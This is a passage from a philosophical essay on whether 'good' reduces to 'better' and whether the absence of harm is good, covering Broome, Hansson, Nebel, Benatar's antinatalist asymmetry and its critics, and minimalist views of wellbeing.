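### Broome's search for a zero

Broome calls a property reducible to its comparative if every statement about the property means the same as some statement about the comparative. For example, "The Mississippi is wide" means that the Mississippi is wider than a typical river. But "An electron has no width" has no comparative equivalent. It implies that nothing is narrower than an electron, and also that the electron's width is zero, which we couldn't learn from a list of what is wider than what. Width is irreducible because it has an absolute zero.

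Goodness would be irreducible too if it had an absolute zero. Broome expects the zero would lie somewhere in the middle of the scale, as it does for attractiveness, and might be vague. His question is separate from whether goodness comes in amounts, because the fact that A is better than B by more than C is better than D is still a fact about betterness.

He argues by elimination. He considers possible sources of a zero for goodness and tries to show that each zero either amounts to a comparison or is the wrong one for ethics.

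The standards we use in ordinary speech supply one kind of zero. The standard for a proposition is its negation, and Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes this exact. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The zero point is the value of a proposition that must be true, such as "Anna has a migraine or she doesn't". Suppose the migraine has a value of −10, its absence has a value of 0, and the chance of a migraine is 30%. The proposition that must be true then has a value of −3, and relative to that, the migraine is at −7 and its absence is at +3.

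By this standard, the absence of a migraine is good, but how good depends on how likely the migraine was. If the chance was one in a thousand, the absence is worth only +0.01. A town that the fever was never likely to reach would gain almost nothing by escaping it, which seems right. For Broome, the important point is that the betterness relation fixes this zero, so goodness is still reducible to betterness. He likewise treats whether a life is worth living as a comparison with dying now or with never having lived.

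He finds one candidate for an irreducible zero in Parfit's discussion of population. A life is empty if it contains none of the things that make lives better or worse, such as pleasure and pain. We could then call a life good if it is better than an empty life. This zero comes from the amounts of pleasure and pain in the life, and there is a natural fact about when those amounts are zero.

Broome replies with a version of Moore's open-question argument. A person who is unconscious from birth to death has an empty life. We can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and if the answer is yes, we would surely call her life bad. But an empty life can't be bad if "good" and "bad" *mean* better and worse than an empty life. Broome therefore says that she has zero wellbeing, but leaves open whether her life has zero goodness.

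The same test is a problem for Broome's own proposal. Everyone agrees that no fever is better than fever, yet we can still sensibly ask whether the absence of fever is good. If being able to ask such a question refutes "better than an empty life" as the meaning of "good", it should also refute "better than its negation". Broome can answer that the person asking is now comparing the absence of fever with a different standard, perhaps a town that is holding a festival. People often do switch standards in ordinary speech, but this answer makes his thesis hard to test, because he can explain any apparent case of plain goodness by a standard that nobody mentioned.

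### Why the evil of death is the value of life

Broome's main example of the harm done by ignoring reduction is Thomas Nagel's essay "Death". Nagel observed that even if dying at 24 is worse than dying at 82, this doesn't show that dying at 82, or even at 806, isn't terrible. Broome thinks that once we know dying at 82 is better than dying at 81 and worse than dying at 84, there is almost nothing left to find out. In his view, whether it is *terrible* depends on which standard we have in mind, such as the normal human lifespan, and choosing a standard adds nothing to our knowledge of death.

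Nagel also saw an asymmetry between life and death. We value life for its positive states and activities, but we mind death because we lose life, not because of the state of being dead. Broome denies that there is any asymmetry to explain. If life is good, it is better than death, and if death is bad, it is worse than life. These are the same comparison, so the experiences that make life good also make death bad, which is why the paper is subtitled "the evil of death is the value of life".

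This lets Broome answer Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because all good and evil consists in sensation, and death ends sensation. Nagel had replied that some evils are never experienced, such as ridicule behind one's back. Broome considers this reply unwise, since a hedonist will deny that such ridicule is bad for anyone who never feels its effects. For Broome, it is enough that death can leave a person with less pleasure than she would otherwise have had. Epicurus also argued that death is absent while we exist and we are absent once it comes. Broome takes this argument more seriously. It leaves a real puzzle about when death deprives us of anything.

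Broome is convincing about death, but death is an easy case for him because the years a dead person misses would have contained good things, and those explain the comparison. An averted fever is different because the only thing missing is bad. The ranking alone probably can't capture this difference. Broome defines a good thing in life as something that makes a life better when there is more of it, other things being equal. Pleasure meets this test, but so does freedom from pain, since of two lives of the same length, the one with more painless hours is better. The test therefore can't support the view that pleasure gives us something while painlessness only spares us something.

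### Hansson's definition

Even if Broome is right that goodness reduces to betterness, we still need a definition that works. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed one that needs neither an indifferent state nor a list of negative facts. Writing "≽" for "is at least as good as", the definition in Hansson (1990), *Defining "good" and "bad" in terms of "better"*, is:

p is good if and only if, for every q, if q ≽ p, then q ≻ ¬q.

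p is bad if and only if, for every q, if p ≽ q, then ¬q ≻ q.

On Hansson's definition, p is good if p, and everything at least as good as p, is better than its own negation. This guarantees that anything better than a good thing is also good, which the negation-related definition does not. Suppose that hearing a tune has a value of 10 and not hearing it 0, while a migraine has a value of 40 and its absence 50. On the negation-related definition, the tune is good and the migraine is bad, although the migraine is better than the tune. Hansson's definition rules this out. If p is good and q is better than p, then everything at least as good as q is also at least as good as p and therefore better than its own negation, so q is good too.

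Hansson's definition also handles a case that Chisholm and Sosa's definitions do not. If stones are indifferent at 0 and clouds are indifferent at 5, their definitions make a state at 3 both good and bad, while Hansson's makes it neither. The state isn't good because the clouds rank above it without being better than their own absence, and it isn't bad because the stones rank below it without being worse than theirs. The result is a neutral band from 0 to 5 instead of a neutral point.

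The drawback is that one odd state can affect every state with a lower value. If the existence of clouds were indifferent and had a value of 1,000, no tune or concert with a lower value could be good.

Hansson (2001), in *Monadic Value Predicates*, points out that people use "good" both when deciding what to do and when comparing things with all else held equal, and that the two uses may need different betterness relations. This would explain why, for a condemned man who must die by hanging or by torture, hanging is good as a choice between the two deaths but bad with all else held equal.

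### Gustafsson's objection

In a 2014 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Gustafsson argues against defining either "good" or "better" in terms of the other. His complaint that such definitions rule out reasonable theories of value is part of this wider objection. A definition should give the meaning of a word, and we shouldn't be able to refute a theory about what is valuable just by consulting a definition.

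Zimmerman's later view, that absences have no intrinsic value, suggests the kind of theory Gustafsson has in mind. Suppose that pleasures are good, pains are bad, and nothing else has any value, not even zero. Suppose also that pleasures and pains come in whole steps, so that the scale runs …, −2, −1, +1, +2, … with nothing between −1 and +1. This theory may be false, but it doesn't seem confused. On the negation-related definition, however, no pleasure is good, because a pleasure can't be better than its absence if its absence isn't on the scale. Hansson's definition has the same result for the same reason. Chisholm and Sosa's definition fails because there is nothing indifferent on the scale to compare a pleasure with.

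A more complex definition that used only the ranking would fail too. If every item moves up one step, −2 takes the place of −1, and the mildest pain (−1) takes the place of the mildest pleasure (+1), but the pattern of what is better than what stays the same. A definition that relies only on this pattern must therefore count both the mildest pain and the mildest pleasure as good, or neither.

Broome's best response is to reject the theory. If being in pain is no worse than not being in pain, it is hard to see what we could mean by calling pain bad. That is a strong reply to this example, but it is an argument about value, and Gustafsson's point is that we should have to give such arguments instead of ruling the theory out by definition.

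### Definitions without negation

Only states of affairs have negations, but people also call paintings and lives good. Erik Carlson has worked on definitions that avoid negation and so could also cover paintings and lives.

One simple way to avoid negation is to use combination instead. We could say that a thing is good if two of it are better than one, and bad if two are worse. Two hours of pleasure are better than one, and two hours of pain are worse. This definition separates −1 from +1 even though nothing lies between them, so it works for the theory on which the earlier definitions failed.

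But this definition excludes the theory that the value of an experience depends on its average pleasantness per hour. On that theory, a second hour exactly as pleasant as the first makes the experience no better. Someone who holds it can consistently think that pleasure is good, but the definition implies that she is contradicting herself. Moore's organic unities raise a similar problem.

In *'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2014), Carlson proposed new definitions and claimed that they do not exclude reasonable theories in this way. Gustafsson (2016) disagrees, as his title, *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, indicates. The combination example suggests why the problem is hard to avoid. To find the zero, a definition has to rely on an assumption about how value behaves under negation or addition, and there may always be a reasonable theory on which that assumption is false.

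Defining "better" in terms of "good" also loses information. In *From Good to Better*, Hansson and Liu (2014) derive a ranking from judgements about what is good in a given context, and report that we can't recover those judgements from the ranking. For example, two critics might both rank a superb concert above a decent one and the decent one above a poor one. Asked about all three together, one critic calls only the superb concert good, while the other calls the decent one good too. Broome could say that the critics agree about value and merely set different standards for the word "good". This description seems natural for critics, but less so for two people who rank all lives in the same order when one thinks nearly every life is good and the other thinks nearly every life is bad. Broome would then expect them to disagree about some further comparison, such as whether it is better that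 those lives are lived than not.

### Better without being good

If betterness is basic, one thing might be better than another even if neither is good or bad. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the more radical possibility that x can be better than y even if neither has any value at all, apart from being better or worse than the other.

One of his examples is a blank canvas. Someone might think that a yellow spot would make it better, without thinking that either the spotted canvas or the blank one is good or bad. In another, your partner moves an armchair whose position you had no opinion about. You say "This is better", because you can now reach the lamp without getting up. It seems you could say this without also thinking that reaching the lamp without getting up is *good*.

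The obvious reply is that the armchair's new position is useful, and so has instrumental value. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that instrumental value may not be a kind of value, just as quicksilver is not a kind of silver. Calling the position useful may only describe what it lets you do. This answer is not very convincing for the armchair, because you would hardly call the new position better unless you cared at least a little about convenience. The canvas is a stronger example, since the person who prefers the spot need not expect it to lead to anything, such as a finished painting.

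Existing theories can also explain how such a comparison could be true. On one family of theories, x is better than y if there is reason to prefer x to y, and that reason need not involve the value of either. Rast, in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, holds that a comparison can be true because one object has an objective property that the other lacks. Having the yellow spot could be such a property. Rønnow-Rasmussen doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he points out that his examples need only make sense. His claim is about the logic of "better", so it doesn't matter whether the spot improves the canvas.

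Chisholm and Sosa's approach can't allow for this. Suppose we extend it to objects, and let r be anything indifferent. The spotted canvas isn't good, so it isn't better than r. The blank canvas isn't bad, so r isn't better than it. By their axiom, the spotted canvas then isn't better than the blank one. Saying that it is better would be a contradiction, so the definition again settles a question that it should leave open. Hansson's neutral band allows such comparisons, at least between states of affairs. In the example with stones and clouds, a state with a value of 3 is better than one with a value of 2, and both are neither good nor bad.

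### Nebel's principles

Jacob Nebel ties "good" and "better" more closely together. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, defends two principles:

- The goodness principle: if x is good and y is better than x, then y is good.
- The badness principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad.

Nebel uses them against Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, who argue that "better than" is not transitive, so that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. He imagines 26 outcomes labelled A to Z. Outcome A contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Outcome Z contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million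 years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, yet many people judge Z to be better than A.

Someone who accepts all these judgements has to give up transitivity, and Nebel shows that they have to give up more. If they think that A is bad, the badness principle implies that B is bad, then C, and so on to Z. But anyone who thinks that a few years of ecstasy outweigh any amount of mild pain will say that Z is good. They therefore have to reject the principle or deny that anything is good or bad, and Nebel finds both options implausible.

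Nebel first defends the principles by appealing to grammar. If Sally is tall and Muggsy is taller than Sally, then Muggsy is tall, provided we keep the same standard for both. Linguists' leading theories explain this whether they take "tall" or "taller" as basic. Nebel also appeals to desire. If we ought to want x, and ought to prefer y to x, it would be very strange if it were false that we ought to want y.

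Temkin offers a possible counterexample in which we make a head of hair slightly patchier while adding many more hairs, and repeat this until there is a large bald spot. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the final one seems bald. Nebel replies that whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy. If many extra hairs can outweigh a slightly bigger bald patch in the comparison, the patch alone shouldn't be enough to make the head not hairy.

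The principles do not contradict Rønnow-Rasmussen, because they apply only when one of the two things being compared is already good or bad. But they limit how his examples can rank against such things. If the spotted canvas isn't good, it can't be better than anything good, however trivial, and if the blank canvas isn't bad, it can't be worse than anything bad.

They don't refute Broome either. Nebel discusses an objection, from the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, to treating "good" exactly like "tall". A life filled only with undeserved suffering might count as good compared with even worse lives, yet its existence would make the world worse. This is a serious problem if "good" can mean better than whatever lives we happen to be discussing. Broome avoids it by asking whether it is better that the life is lived than that it is not, and that comparison doesn't change when we mention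 worse lives.

### What this means for an averted harm

The present state of the town that escaped the fever is better than an epidemic and worse than the same state with a new orchestra that people enjoy. If Broome is right, once we have made every such comparison, there is nothing left to discover about whether the absence of fever is good. The mayor and the visitor who asked to see the good thing could then agree about all the facts and differ only in what they were comparing the town with.

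This wouldn't make prevention less important. Betterness can come in amounts, so preventing two thousand fevers can be a bigger improvement than preventing one thousand. A health service choosing between two programmes needs to know which outcome is better, and perhaps by how much, but it doesn't need to know whether either outcome is good.

If goodness is something more than betterness, two people could agree on every comparison and one of them could still be wrong about whether the absence of fever is good. This matters most for arguments with premises about what is good. Bradley objects that Benatar's argument against having children conflicts with the most promising definitions of "good" in terms of "better". If Gustafsson is right, Benatar can reply that these definitions exclude his theory without showing that it is false. If Broome is right, Benatar can't give that reply, and when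 he says that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, he has to name something that it is better than.

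## Whether the absence of harm is good

The South African philosopher David Benatar says that when someone never exists, the absence of her pain is better than the pain she would have felt if she had existed. In a 1997 article and the 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, he used this comparison to argue that coming into existence is always a harm, however happy the life is.

### Benatar's four claims

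Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, restates the claims behind the argument. In slightly different words, they are:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when pain is absent, even if nobody exists to enjoy being free of it.
4. It is not bad when pleasure is absent, unless somebody is deprived of it.

Benatar uses pleasure and pain as examples of benefits and harms of every kind. He asks what is better *for the person*, not whether the world would be better with her in it.

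Suppose Anna's life would contain one migraine and a hundred concerts that she enjoys. On Benatar's view, the absence of the migraine counts in favour of her never existing. The concerts would be good for her, but he thinks they give existence no advantage, because if she never existed, nobody would be missing them. So never existing is better in one respect and worse in none, which makes it better overall.

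Adding a thousand more concerts wouldn't change this result, and neither would replacing the migraine with a stubbed toe. The argument applies to any life with something bad in it, which includes every human life so far. According to the University of Cape Town's abstract of *Better Never to Have Been*, it would also be better if no new people came into existence and humanity died out as a result.

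Benatar regards the difference between absent pains and absent pleasures as a basic moral truth, but he doesn't ask readers to take it on trust. He argues that it best explains four judgements that most people already accept:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. (This is close to what philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.)
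- It is strange to have a child because the child will benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child will suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they created someone who suffers. Nobody can regret, for a child's sake, having failed to create someone happy.
- We are rightly sad about people who suffer in distant places, but we needn't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

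If the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad, all four judgments make sense. The empty island supports Benatar particularly well, because the negation-related definition counts the missing pleasures there as evils, and hardly anyone thinks of uninhabited islands that way.

### Bradley's objection

Bradley argues that Benatar's claims conflict with the meanings of "good" and "better". He accepts for the sake of argument that only pleasure and pain have value in themselves. He disputes Benatar's claim that the pleasure in a person's life is *not better* than the absence of pleasure when that person never exists.

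On the negation-related definition, if it is good that John feels some pleasure, then his feeling it is better than his not feeling it. Benatar denies that it is better.

Chisholm and Sosa's definition leads to the same conclusion. They proved that a good thing is better than anything that isn't good. Benatar agrees that pleasure is good and that the absence of pleasure is not good when nobody exists. It follows that the pleasure is better than its absence.

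Their definition of "same value" produces a further contradiction. Benatar presumably doesn't think that the absence of pleasure is better than pleasure. If neither is better than the other, they have the same value. But the absence isn't good, so the pleasure can't be good either, which contradicts Benatar's initial claim that pleasure is good.

Bradley's objection needs only some necessary connection between a thing's being good and its being better than something. It would therefore survive even if Gustafsson is right to reject these definitions, and even if "better" is not the basic idea. Bradley (2013) gives a simpler version in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*: if pleasure were good in itself but no better than its absence, goodness and betterness would not be necessarily connected. This version is harder to resist, because it would be odd to tell Anna's parents that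 a hundred concerts would be very good for her, but that this is no reason at all to prefer the situation that contains them.

### Two ways out

Benatar thinks that pleasure is better than its absence for someone who exists. If Anna is alive and misses the concert, she loses something. Bradley therefore asks what could make the absence of pleasure different when the person doesn't exist, and considers two answers.

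One answer is that the absence of pleasure has a value of zero when the person exists, but no value, not even zero, when she doesn't. Only things with some value can be better or worse than one another, so pleasure would not be better than its absence when she doesn't exist. Benatar's book suggests this answer with the remark that the absent pleasures of someone who never exists are not states of a person.

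Bradley replies with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child called John. If they don't, John won't exist and will have neither pleasure nor pain. If the absence of his pleasure has no value because it isn't a state of any person, the absence of his pain has no value for the same reason. The absence of his pain then can't be better than the pain he would have had, and Benatar loses the only advantage he claimed for never existing. This reply seems decisive, because any reason for denying value to absent pleasures that appeals only to the missing person also applies to absent pains.

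The other answer is that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, like the loss of the pyramids and the extinction of the panda. Neither is better, and they aren't equal either. Bradley sees three obstacles:

- Benatar needs pain to be comparable with its absence when nobody exists, and there seems to be no reason to treat pleasure differently except that his argument requires it.
- It is hard to see what sort of value an absence could have that would put it on a separate scale from pleasures.
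- If absences are comparable with one another, and pleasures with pains, then the comparison Benatar accepts between pain and its absence links everything together. By transitivity, Bradley says, pleasure must be comparable with its absence after all.

The last of these doesn't work as it stands. Losing both the pyramids and the panda is worse than losing either one, but we can't infer from this how to rank the two single losses. Similarly, a concert and the absence of a concert could both be better than a migraine even if we couldn't rank them against each other. The first obstacle is more serious, because overcoming it requires an explanation that Benatar hasn't given.

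Bradley concludes that existing is better than never existing in one way and worse in another, so a life is worth starting if its good outweighs its bad. He adds that Benatar can't avoid this conclusion just by rejecting the two definitions. He must also offer others or explain what justifies moving from claims about what is good to claims about what is better.

### Benatar's replies

Benatar answered Bradley in a 2013 article. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, reports Benatar's reply to the argument from the negation-related definition. Benatar says that if p is the presence of pleasure, we can take "not p" to mean the absence of pleasure *when somebody is deprived of it*. Pleasure counts as good because it is better than that absence, but this implies nothing about the absence of pleasure when nobody exists.

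This reply has some merit, because anyone who calls a concert good is probably picturing a person who would otherwise have stayed at home. But "Anna doesn't enjoy a concert" is true both when she stays at home and when she never exists. If we consider only the evening at home, we are no longer comparing the concert with its negation. The reply also doesn't affect Chisholm and Sosa's definition, because it compares the concert with something indifferent.

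A more far-reaching reply concerns the word "good" itself. In a passage from the 2013 article quoted by Piller (2022), in *Benatar’s Anti-Natalism*, Benatar says that he never claimed that the absence of pain is intrinsically good, only that it is better than the presence of pain. Benatar had already explained this in 2012, when he separated the intrinsic value of each item from its relative value:

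| | Intrinsic value | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's migraine, if she exists | bad | worse than its absence |
| No migraine, because she never exists | neutral | better than the migraine |
| Anna's concert, if she exists | good | not better than its absence |
| No concert, because she never exists | neutral | not worse than the concert |

On Benatar's view, the absence of harm to people who never exist is neutral in itself. His view is commonly misunderstood to imply that the world contains a separate good for every torture that never happens to each of these people.

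But the table also makes Bradley's question more pressing. The intrinsic values are symmetrical, since the migraine is below neutral, the concert is above it and both absences are neutral. If those values settled the comparisons, the concert would be better than its absence, just as the migraine is worse than its absence. The asymmetry must therefore come from something else. In *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, Lohmar objects that such a view conflicts with the plausible principle that comparative value can't vary unless intrinsic value does. Suppose that missing the concert is neutral in itself for Anna when she is alive. For Benatar, the concert is then better than its absence if she stays at home but not if she never exists, even though both absences are neutral.

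Lohmar also says that views like Benatar's have a problem with transitivity. Imagine two lives without any pain, one with ten concerts and one with a hundred. By Benatar's claims, neither is better than never existing, and neither is worse, since neither contains any harm. If each is therefore equal to never existing, the two lives should be equal to each other, but the life with a hundred concerts is plainly better. Benatar could avoid this by saying that the lives and non-existence are incomparable, but he would then need to give the explanation that Bradley asked for.

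Benatar's best attempt at an argument relies on an ambiguity in "pleasure is intrinsically good". This could mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have pleasure. He accepts only the first. To show what is wrong with the second, he invents "shmersons", possible creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. Benatar finds it bizarre to say that the absence of shmersons is worse than their existence would be, and many readers will agree.

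However, we can ask the same question about pain. There could be creatures for whom every breeze would be agony. If pain is bad only in the sense that it is bad for sentient beings to feel it, then it is no better that these creatures don't exist. Benatar has to say that it *is* better, and most people would probably agree, which is a point in his favour. But the ambiguity alone doesn't explain why pain and pleasure differ here.

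Benatar also offers an analogy with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but can recover quickly, while Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks that pleasure is likewise good for those who exist, and that its absence is no loss to those who don't. The philosopher Skott Brill objected that a quick recovery is useful only as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that he needed an example of a good whose absence doesn't deprive the person who lacks it, and that for people who exist, only instrumental goods can provide one. That explains why he chose the example, but not why we should extend it to pleasure. Healthy doesn't need the capacity because there is nothing to recover from, whereas pleasure, on Benatar's own view, isn't merely a remedy.

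### What the argument rests on

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that if the absence of pain is good, the absence of pleasure must be bad. In a reply that Piller quotes at length, Benatar agreed that we could say this without any logical error. But he thinks we shouldn't, because we would then have to give up the four judgements about procreation, regret and distant islands.

This is also his real answer to Bradley. He believes that the absence of pain is better and the absence of pleasure not worse because these claims explain things we already think, not because any definition entitles him to them. Once we accept the claims, his conclusion follows almost immediately, so his argument depends almost entirely on whether they are the best explanation available.

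Harman's own explanation is that we have stronger reasons to avoid causing suffering than to cause good experiences. Draper finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why giving an existing person decades of happiness seems so much more important than creating a new person who will have decades of happiness.

Rivka Weinberg's explanation is that only people who exist at some time have interests. If we create a miserable child, someone's interests suffer, but if we fail to create a happy child, no one's do. Benatar replies that Weinberg looks only at what happens when we break the supposed duties. Looking at what happens when we keep them would give the opposite result, because nobody exists to benefit if we don't create a miserable child, but somebody does if we create a happy one.

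That is a good reply, but Piller gives a reason to look only at the broken duties. Perhaps we have a duty not to do something when somebody would have a complaint if we did it. A miserable child could complain of having been born, but a child we never have can't complain of anything. This explains the judgement about duties without saying that absent pains are good. It doesn't explain why we needn't be sad about empty islands, and Benatar insists that his critics should explain all four judgements, preferably with a single explanation.

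Draper accepts all four of Benatar's claims without reaching his conclusion, and traces them to a difference between pain and pleasure. Pain is bad unconditionally, while pleasure is good only if the person exists at some time. So if Anna exists, both her migraine and her concerts count. If she never exists, the migraine still counts against the life she would have had, but the concerts don't count in its favor.

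The standards for comparing the two outcomes therefore depend on which one is actual. Benatar in effect uses only the standard that applies either way, that pain is bad, and by that standard never existing is better. Draper thinks that we should apply both sets of standards and compare the results. By the standards that hold if Anna exists, her life of one migraine and a hundred concerts is much better than never existing, but by those that hold if she doesn't, it is slightly worse. Because the results differ, the two outcomes are incomparable.

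If Anna's life would be miserable, her never existing would be better by both sets of standards, so we can call it better without qualification. Draper derives the four judgements from this. For example, we can cite a child's misery as a reason against having her, but we can't cite her happiness as a reason in favour, because a happy life is incomparable with never existing rather than better than it.

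Draper gives a reason, missing from Bradley's second way out, why pleasure is incomparable with its absence even though pain is comparable with its own. But this reason preserves Benatar's premises while undermining his conclusion, because on this account it is no longer better for Anna never to exist. If Benatar insisted on using only the shared standard, he would have to say that a wonderful life with one stubbed toe is worse than no life, and he would gain no explanatory power. Draper admits that the underlying difference between pleasure and pain is itself "extremely puzzling", so neither of them has fully explained the judgements.

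### Piller's two standpoints

Piller also thinks that the comparison depends on whether the person exists, but draws a different lesson. A student choosing between two universities may be happy at either, because she will come to value whatever her university offers, so which is better for her may depend on which she attends. Existence and non-existence are an extreme case of this. A person who exists has interests by which to judge the alternatives, but if she never exists, nothing is good, bad, better or worse for her.

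| | Judged by the interests of Anna, who exists | Judged on the assumption that Anna never exists |
|---|---|---|
| The migraine | existing has a disadvantage | existing has no disadvantage |
| The concerts | existing has an advantage | existing has no advantage |

Benatar judges the migraine by the interests Anna has if she exists, and the concerts on the assumption that she never exists. Each comparison is true from its own standpoint, but we can't combine them. If that were allowed, we could also swap the standpoints, judging the concerts by Anna's interests and the migraine on the assumption that she never exists. We would then have to conclude that a life of torture with one pleasant afternoon is better than no life.

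Bradley says that one of Benatar's premises is incoherent, whereas Piller says that both comparisons can be true but the inference from them is invalid. Piller's diagnosis fits Benatar's reasoning well, but Benatar would reject part of it, because he says he judges both outcomes by the interests the person would have if she existed. Piller answers that the absence of pleasure is a disadvantage by those interests, since Anna would want her concerts. That seems right, and it leaves Benatar with only his appeal to the four judgements.

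Piller's point also challenges Draper's view. If nothing is better or worse for someone who never exists, it is unclear how Anna's pain could be unconditionally bad for her while her pleasure is not unconditionally good for her. Philosophers also dispute whether never existing can be better for anyone. Even if it can, Benatar still needs to show that pleasure doesn't count, and he hasn't.

### Views on which nothing is independently good

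A more direct way to conclude that Anna's concerts don't make existing better than never existing is to deny that pleasure is good in itself. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) describes a family of views that have no independent goods, so things make a life better only by reducing or preventing what makes it bad. A concert can still be good for Anna on these views if it relieves her loneliness or keeps her from brooding, but a concert that didn't relieve or prevent anything bad would not make her life better.

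Minimalists disagree about what is bad:

- On Lukas Gloor's view, tranquilism, it is craving, meaning a felt need to change something about one's present experience. A pain that one had no craving to end would not be bad in itself.
- On Christoph Fehige's view, antifrustrationism, it is a frustrated preference, even if the person never learns of the frustration. Creating a new preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing.
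- Magnus Vinding has described minimalist versions of theories that list several objective goods. Being controlled by others makes a life worse, for instance, but full autonomy only brings it up to an untroubled level.

Bradley's objection does not apply to these minimalist views. He showed that if pleasure is good, it must be better than its absence, but minimalists deny that pleasure is good except as a means. They therefore reject Benatar's second claim, that the presence of pleasure is good, which he thought nobody would dispute.

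The minimalist scale has a top, but nothing on it ranks above neutral. Chisholm and Sosa define something as intrinsically good if it is better than something indifferent, so nothing on this scale meets their definition.

The table below compares minimalism with the more familiar view that we subtract the bad from the good. It uses invented numbers and the simplest version of each view, and leaves out effects on other people.

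| | Good things | Bad things | Good minus bad | Minimalist view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untroubled life without pleasures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blissful life with nothing bad in it | 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Blissful life with one migraine | 1,000 | 10 | +990 | −10 |
| Life of agony and greater bliss | 1,000 | 500 | +500 | −500 |

On minimalist views, an untroubled life, a flawless blissful life and an empty world are equally good, and nothing is better. Gloor's tranquilism explicitly counts the absence of consciousness as optimal, alongside meditative calm and dreamless sleep. But minimalists can still care whether actual people live or die. Ajantaival stresses that a life can be well worth protecting for what it does for others. Some minimalist views also count an early death as bad for the person who dies, because it ruins her plans or frustrates her wish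 to live.

### Is a perfect world better than an empty one?

Minimalism implies that a bare rock is neither better nor worse than a planet where billions of people love one another, make music and discover things, and where nobody is ever troubled by anything. It also implies that the rock is better if one person on that planet has a single migraine that prevents nothing worse. Many people will take this as proof that minimalism is false.

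One of Ajantaival's replies to thought experiments of this kind is that our intuitions about them come from ordinary life, where music comforts people and friends protect one another, and we may not manage to leave these effects out when told to. This is probably true to some extent, but the planet still seems better to many people when its inhabitants are described as needing no comfort or protection.

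Another reply is that we underrate the untroubled state by thinking of it as a blank. Someone entirely free of tension, boredom and unease might already feel as good as anyone can. Ajantaival suggests that we rarely if ever reach such a state while awake, and that people who examine their pleasures closely often find nothing in them that is the true opposite of suffering. If so, the blissful life may be no better than the untroubled one. But this doesn't explain why the planet is no better than the rock. If being untroubled feels wonderful, that seems to be a reason to think the planet has something the rock lacks.

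Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, points out that we can't define a bad feature of a life as one that makes the life worse than it would be without that feature. When Ash loses his sense of taste and gets no pleasure from chocolate, his life is worse than usual, but he has only lost a good. Woodard therefore calls a feature good if it makes a life better than a neutral feature in its place would, and bad if it makes the life worse. He notes that this test may fail for tranquillity. If losing tranquillity always means being disturbed, nothing neutral can replace it, so we can't use the test to decide whether a tranquil person has something good or merely lacks something bad.

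Minimalists can also point to the last row of the table. If good things can always make up for bad ones, a life with enough bliss is better than an untroubled life, even if it also contains long stretches of unbearable agony. Applied across different people, the same reasoning could justify creating a hell to please those who are already blissful. Ajantaival thinks these results are worse than anything minimalism implies.

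They are hard to accept, but we don't have to become minimalists to avoid them. Ajantaival lists other views that avoid them too. Some philosophers hold that pleasure is good in itself but can't compensate for suffering, and others that no amount of good can outweigh torture, though it can outweigh milder pains. Either group could say that the perfect planet is better than the rock while denying that its bliss could make up for anyone's agony. So minimalism's strongest argument, that bliss can't make up for agony, doesn't show that bliss is worth nothing.

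### Four verdicts on one absent pain

Anna's not having a migraine can be neutral in itself and still better than her having one, so two of the verdicts below are compatible. One is about whether the absence of a harm is good, bad or neutral in itself, and the other is about how it compares with the harm.

| Verdict on the absent migraine | Who reaches it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Von Wright in 1963 | Anna prefers it to its negation, and "good" means nothing more than this. |
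| Neutral | Brogan in 1919; Chisholm | It has the same value as other absences, or as something indifferent. |
| Good only by comparison | Benatar; Draper; minimalists such as Ajantaival; Piller, if Anna exists | It is better than the migraine. For Benatar and Draper, this is so even if Anna never exists. |
| Without value | Zimmerman's later view; Piller, if Anna never exists | For Zimmerman, such absences have no intrinsic value, not even zero. For Piller, there is nobody for whom it could have value. |

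## Whether existing can be better for a person than never existing

Benatar thinks that never existing would have been better for Anna, and Bradley thinks that her hundred concerts can make existing better for her. Many philosophers reject both claims because they doubt that a life can be better or worse for a person than no life at all. In an old Jewish joke, life is so terrible that it would have been better not to be born, but hardly anyone is so lucky. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) mention in *Better to Be Than Not to BE?* that Freud found the joke nonsensical because someone who is never born isn't there for anything to be good for.

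Comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Non-comparativists say that it is never better, worse or equally good for a person. The dispute is about lives of a particular quality, so a comparativist need not think that merely being alive is a benefit. It concerns whether existing is better for the person, not whether the world is better with that person in it.

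### Parfit and Broome's argument

In 1984, Parfit wrote that causing someone to exist can't be better for that person, because the alternative would not have been worse for them. Broome later set out the reasoning more fully. Applied to Anna, it has three premises:

1. If existing is better for Anna than never existing, then never existing is worse for her than existing.
2. If never existing is worse for her than existing, then it would have been worse for her if she had never existed.
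3. If she had never existed, nothing would have been better or worse for her.

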